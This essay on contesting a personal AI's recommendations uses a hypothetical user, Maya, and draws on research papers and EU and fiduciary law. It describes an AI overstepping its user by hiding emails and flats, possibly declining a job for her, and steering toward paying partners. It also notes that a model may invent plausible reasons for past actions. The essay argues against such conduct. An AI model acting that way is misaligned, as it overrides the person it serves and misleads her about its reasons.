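Huang and Grote also separate the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. Their definition requires only the first, which means enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error. This is a sensible threshold for a personal AI. If Maya says "It was the flat", the AI should look again, even if she has no survey of the damp.

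Kars Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI much more broadly. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes their definition, which requires a system to be open to human intervention throughout its life and to establish "a procedural relationship between decision subjects and human controllers". Their framework lists five features of systems and six development practices, but nobody had validated it by 2023. Under their definition, people can object before a system has made any decisions, while its designers are still choosing what it will predict.

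Huang and Grote prefer the narrow definition because the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may differ from what one person needs to dispute one decision. That is a good reason to design the two kinds of explanation separately, but the narrow definition leaves out much of what Maya may want to dispute. For simplicity, it assumes that the system decides alone, whereas her AI mostly advises. It would let her correct the entry about the flat, but not object to the designers' choice to forecast what she would want after a month at home. She needs the broad definition for that, because the choice affects every major recommendation without being a mistake in any particular one.

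### Grounds for a challenge

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) asks what evidence should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. In the paper's main example, a bank can't observe in advance whether an applicant will repay a loan, so it estimates the probability of repayment, *p*, from facts about her, *x*, and lends if *p* is above a threshold, τ. For Maya's AI, the unobserved fact is what she would want after a month, and the AI recommends declining if it estimates that the probability she would decline is above some threshold.

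The simplest ground for a challenge is a wrong fact in *x*. If the applicant can prove the true value, and the bank's own model gives a different answer with it, the decision should be overturned. The bank can hardly object without casting doubt on its model. A payslip can prove a salary, but Maya's main evidence about the flat is her memory. Her memory can be wrong, but she is still better placed to know the facts than software that has read only her messages.

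The AI may also have missed evidence. A student flagged for cheating by a program might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts that the program never took into account. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker's models make the best possible use of the facts they have. Maya's father, for example, may have told her over lunch that he wants her to go. No message records this, so the AI couldn't have known, but its forecast should take it into account once she mentions it. A bank's model usually has no place to enter such a fact, while a language model can read it in a sentence. But the language model might give the fact too much weight because it is the last thing she said.

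A less obvious ground for a challenge is that models that are equally accurate overall can make different predictions about the same person. This can happen because developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the developer trains ten equally accurate versions of Maya's AI, and six predict that she would decline while four predict that she would accept. Whichever answer her records support, at least four versions are wrong, so a version picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. Maya can't train ten models herself, so the developer would have to run this check and tell her the result. Even if all ten made the same prediction, they could all be wrong, because they were trained on the same messages.

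A faulty rule is harder to prove, and Freiesleben and colleagues don't include it among their grounds. They do discuss explanations that conflict with common sense, such as one showing that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances of approval. Such an explanation suggests the model goes wrong somewhere near the applicant's case, but it doesn't show that the bank was wrong to reject her.

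Huang and Grote describe a more promising challenge, in which someone argues that a rule works for most people but not for them. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can accept that the model is 95% accurate and still argue that he belongs to the other 5%. Maya's AI might have learned from other users that people who regret one move usually regret the next. She could reply that she knew nobody in the last city and has three close friends in this one.

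A rule can also use information that it shouldn't. Huang and Grote think a job applicant should be able to object that he would have been hired if he were white, even if an extra year's experience would also have got him the job. Maya could likewise object whenever her friends' salaries change the advice, even if they aren't the main reason.

### An idealisation the user does not accept

Maya could also accept every fact and every rule and still object to what the AI is trying to predict. She might say, "You may be right about what I'd want after four weeks at home, but I don't see why that should count." The AI could not answer this objection by citing any of her messages.

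Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about the decision-maker's standards, such as a student's argument that schools shouldn't penalise the use of AI in exams. This suits their purpose because the school sets the standard. But a personal AI is supposed to apply the user's own standard, so a user who rejects the standard it applied has the strongest objection.

Maya shouldn't have to prove anything to make this objection. If she says she doesn't accept a month at home as the test, the AI should stop basing its advice on it and ask what she would accept instead. She might choose a weekend in the new city or a talk with her father. She might reject idealisation altogether, in which case the AI should work from what she says she wants.

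This would let her reject any idealisation whose result she dislikes. The AI can point out that she chose the month's reflection in January and is dropping it on the first day it has produced a result she dislikes. If she still wants to drop it, the AI should comply, but keep a dated note of the change. If she later notices that she has done this four times, always just before spending a lot of money, she may decide to set herself a stricter rule.

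### A challenge from start to finish

The process starts with a record of what the AI did, the premises it relied on, the idealisation it used and the version of the model that was running. The system has to make this record when it acts, because if Maya asks a language model in June why it hid an email in April, the model may invent a plausible reason.

She then changes the premise she disputes from "regretted her last move" to "regretted the damp flat". The AI should show her any entries it derived from the old premise, such as "dislikes upheaval", because otherwise the mistake will stay in her profile. If the developer trained the model on her messages, editing her profile won't change what the model has already learned.

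Huang and Grote give a reason to let people read the record instead of relying on explanations to expose mistakes. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her that it would have approved her with a lower ratio, that would reveal the error, but it might equally tell her about some other change that would have led to approval. Asking her to confirm the figures is simpler and more reliable. The bank can then correct them and run her application again.

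The AI should rerun its recommendation many times, with and without the correction, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The system shouldn't tell the model that Maya has complained or which answer she wants, since it might simply agree with her. It should also rerun other recommendations that used the old entry. In an invented example, Maya might receive this report:

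| Recommendation | With the old entry | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **The job offer** | Decline in 85 of 100 runs | Decline in 55 of 100 runs |
| **Flats in the new city** | Show short lets only | Show all lets |
| **Recruiters in other cities** | Hide their emails | Show their emails |
| **Sundays** | Keep free for her father | Keep free for her father |

The correction greatly weakens the advice about the job but doesn't reverse it, so something else in the AI's forecast must also count against the move, probably her father's illness. She can challenge that next. The report should also list what she can no longer change, such as an email from April about a post that someone else now holds.

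Maya may want to test other changes. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which lets people run the model on a limited set of alternative facts of their choice. Huang and Grote make a similar proposal, partly because a company that chooses the explanations can pick ones that serve its interests. They would limit the number of queries, since somebody with unlimited access might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. This risk is smaller when most of the information in the model is about the person asking, although the company would still have to protect what it learned from other users.

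Corrections can be mistaken too. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that people be able to see when an intervention begins and ends, stop it quickly and undo its effects. Maya should therefore be able to see which of her corrections are active, and to restore the old entry if she decides after a lonely month in a dry flat that it was right.

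### Attacking a premise and seeing the result

Some systems represent a recommendation as a set of arguments that users can attack. In a scheme that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out in 1995, an argument stands if every argument attacking it falls, and it falls if any argument attacking it stands. Suppose Maya's AI starts with the first three of these arguments:

- **A:** Maya would decline, because she regretted her last move.
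- **B:** She regretted the flat, not the move.
- **C:** She went on sending unhappy messages after she had changed flats.
- **D:** Those later messages were about a friend's illness.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands, B falls and A stands. Maya then adds D, which attacks C. Now D stands, C falls, B stands and A falls. She has removed the support for the recommendation by supplying one fact, and she can see how.

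This works only if the system computes its advice from the arguments, rather than generating the arguments afterwards. The method also works much better for predictions based on a few clear premises than for those based on many weak cues.

Conflicts between values raise another problem. "Her father needs her" and "she wants more demanding work" may both be true but support opposite recommendations, so the system needs a way to determine which is stronger. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Algocate, an interactive tool by Henin and Le Métayer that generates evidence for and against a decision. They consider it hard to use in practice because it needs a complete logical statement of the norms behind a decision and a ranking of the arguments by strength. For Maya, that would mean ranking her values in advance, which she may be unable to do. A personal AI could use arguments to settle the facts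 and let her weigh the values herself.

### Who should hear the dispute?

Many disputes don't need a judge, because Maya is the best authority on what she regretted and the only authority on which idealisation she accepts. A judge is needed when she and the company disagree about what the system did, for example if she suspects that it still uses an entry she deleted or favours employers who pay the company. Huang and Grote regard contestation as adversarial for this reason. A company has a motive to hide its errors, because admitting them may lead to legal claims or a loss of customers' trust.

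A second model could read the AI's records within minutes and report, for instance, that the AI was still hiding long lets after the correction. The second model should come from a different company and examine the original records, not a summary by the AI it is checking. Even so, it might make the same mistakes as the AI, and Maya would have to let another company read her private messages.

Maya's sister would remember the damp flat, but she can't inspect the software. She may also have a stake in the outcome, since she will have to make the hospital visits if Maya leaves. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know how a system works and can help people decide what to ask it. They compare a case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches the right questions, because the patient may know every relevant fact without knowing which ones are relevant. A case worker would be useful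 to Maya, but companies would probably not pay for one every time a user disputed a recommendation.

A regulator or court can demand internal records, but it would take far too long to help with a job offer and is better suited to finding faults that affect many users. Suppose the AI should favour partner companies in 50% of close decisions but does so in 55%. If Maya makes 40 such decisions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Over 10,000 decisions by different users, chance would seldom move the figure by more than one percentage point. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 14 experts about AI in public services, distinguishes individual challenges from collective ones, and court cases from other channels. Steering by a personal AI calls for collective action because no single user could detect it.

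### What European law provides in late 2026

If Maya lived in the European Union, two articles of its data-protection law, the GDPR, would matter most. Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Such decisions are lawful only in certain cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. Even after consenting, Maya could ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. For these decisions, Article 15 would also entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

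The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Providing the algorithm or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet that requirement.

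The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, so a language model's plausible story about why it might have reached a decision presumably wouldn't qualify. But the Court also suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. Both Huang and Grote and Freiesleben and colleagues give good reasons to think that explanations of this kind often fail to show whether a decision was wrong.

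Under the ruling summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A similar arrangement would let an outside body examine a personal AI without publishing how it works.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for the main elements of the decision and the role the AI played in it. Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, since it isn't among the postponed provisions in the amended text (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act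 Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The right may therefore have little practical effect before then, though the Act's article on application dates doesn't cover how the two fit together.

The GDPR may change too. On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on amendments. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says these would let organisations treat a request for data as excessive if they could show "an abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests only to cause harm. That shouldn't affect a user who honestly disputes several entries. The amendments aren't law yet, and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported in October that the European Parliament still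 had to adopt its position.

### Decisions about a person and actions for a person

If the new firm's recruitment software had rejected Maya, she could probably demand an explanation from the firm once the AI Act's rules apply in full, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. She probably couldn't demand one if her own AI turned the firm down, because personal agents aren't on the list as such. Article 86 also puts the duty to explain on the "deployer", the person or organisation using the system, and the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities.

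The GDPR fits her situation better. The Court treated a company-generated credit profile as something the customer could obtain, so the entry "regretted her last move" should be covered too. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but it is much less clear how she could show that a forecast of what she would want after a month is inaccurate.

Article 22 is less helpful. If the AI gives advice and Maya clicks "approve", she has presumably made the decision herself, however persuasive the advice was. If the AI declines the job on its own, the article might apply, but by then only the firm can restore the offer. Hiding a single email or flat would rarely count as a serious effect, even though a year of such choices could determine where she lives.

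These laws mainly protect people from organisations that judge them for their own purposes. A bank, for example, may reasonably reject an applicant's view of what makes a loan too risky. But a personal AI that claims to act on Maya's values has no such reason to reject her view of what those values are.

The law on people who act for others is a closer match. Solicitors, trustees and many other representatives are fiduciaries, so they must be loyal to the people they serve and mustn't secretly profit from their position. Someone who acts as another person's agent must generally also stay within the authority they were given and follow that person's lawful instructions. A human agent who turned down Maya's job because he expected her to thank him later would breach those duties, even if she did thank him. An agent's duties are a better model for an AI than those of a trustee, who may have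 the power to refuse a beneficiary's request. Calling an AI a fiduciary therefore wouldn't by itself settle whether it could overrule its user.

Fiduciary law would also make Maya's case easier to prove. She can't show that a forecast of her reflective wishes is false, but she might be able to show that the company took an undisclosed fee from an employer, which can be a breach even if the advice was good. The company would have to owe the duties, since software legally can't. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen object that such a company's duties to its users would conflict with its duties to its shareholders. This conflict would be hard to avoid for a free personal AI funded by advertisers, and smaller for one its users paid for.

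Guardianship law deals most directly with predicting what someone wants. A court can appoint a guardian to decide for an adult who can't, traditionally according to her best interests. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention called on states to help people make their own decisions instead of appointing others to decide for them. It said that if significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, decisions must be based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of her best interests.

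That standard resembles what Maya's AI does with her messages, but it applies only when nobody can find out what she wants, and Maya has said that she wants the job. The psychiatrist George Szmukler argues that a person's will, meaning her deeply held and fairly stable values, should usually take priority when it conflicts with what she prefers at the moment. A defender of the AI might apply this argument to Maya, but Szmukler is concerned with cases such as severe mental illness, where there may be strong evidence of a sudden break with how someone has long lived. Wanting a better-paid job isn't evidence of such a break.

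Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Anyone who says she is unable must establish that separately, and she can dispute it in court. A company that wanted its AI to override users for the sake of their deeper values would be claiming a power much like a guardian's, and should have to prove in the same way that the user can't decide for herself.
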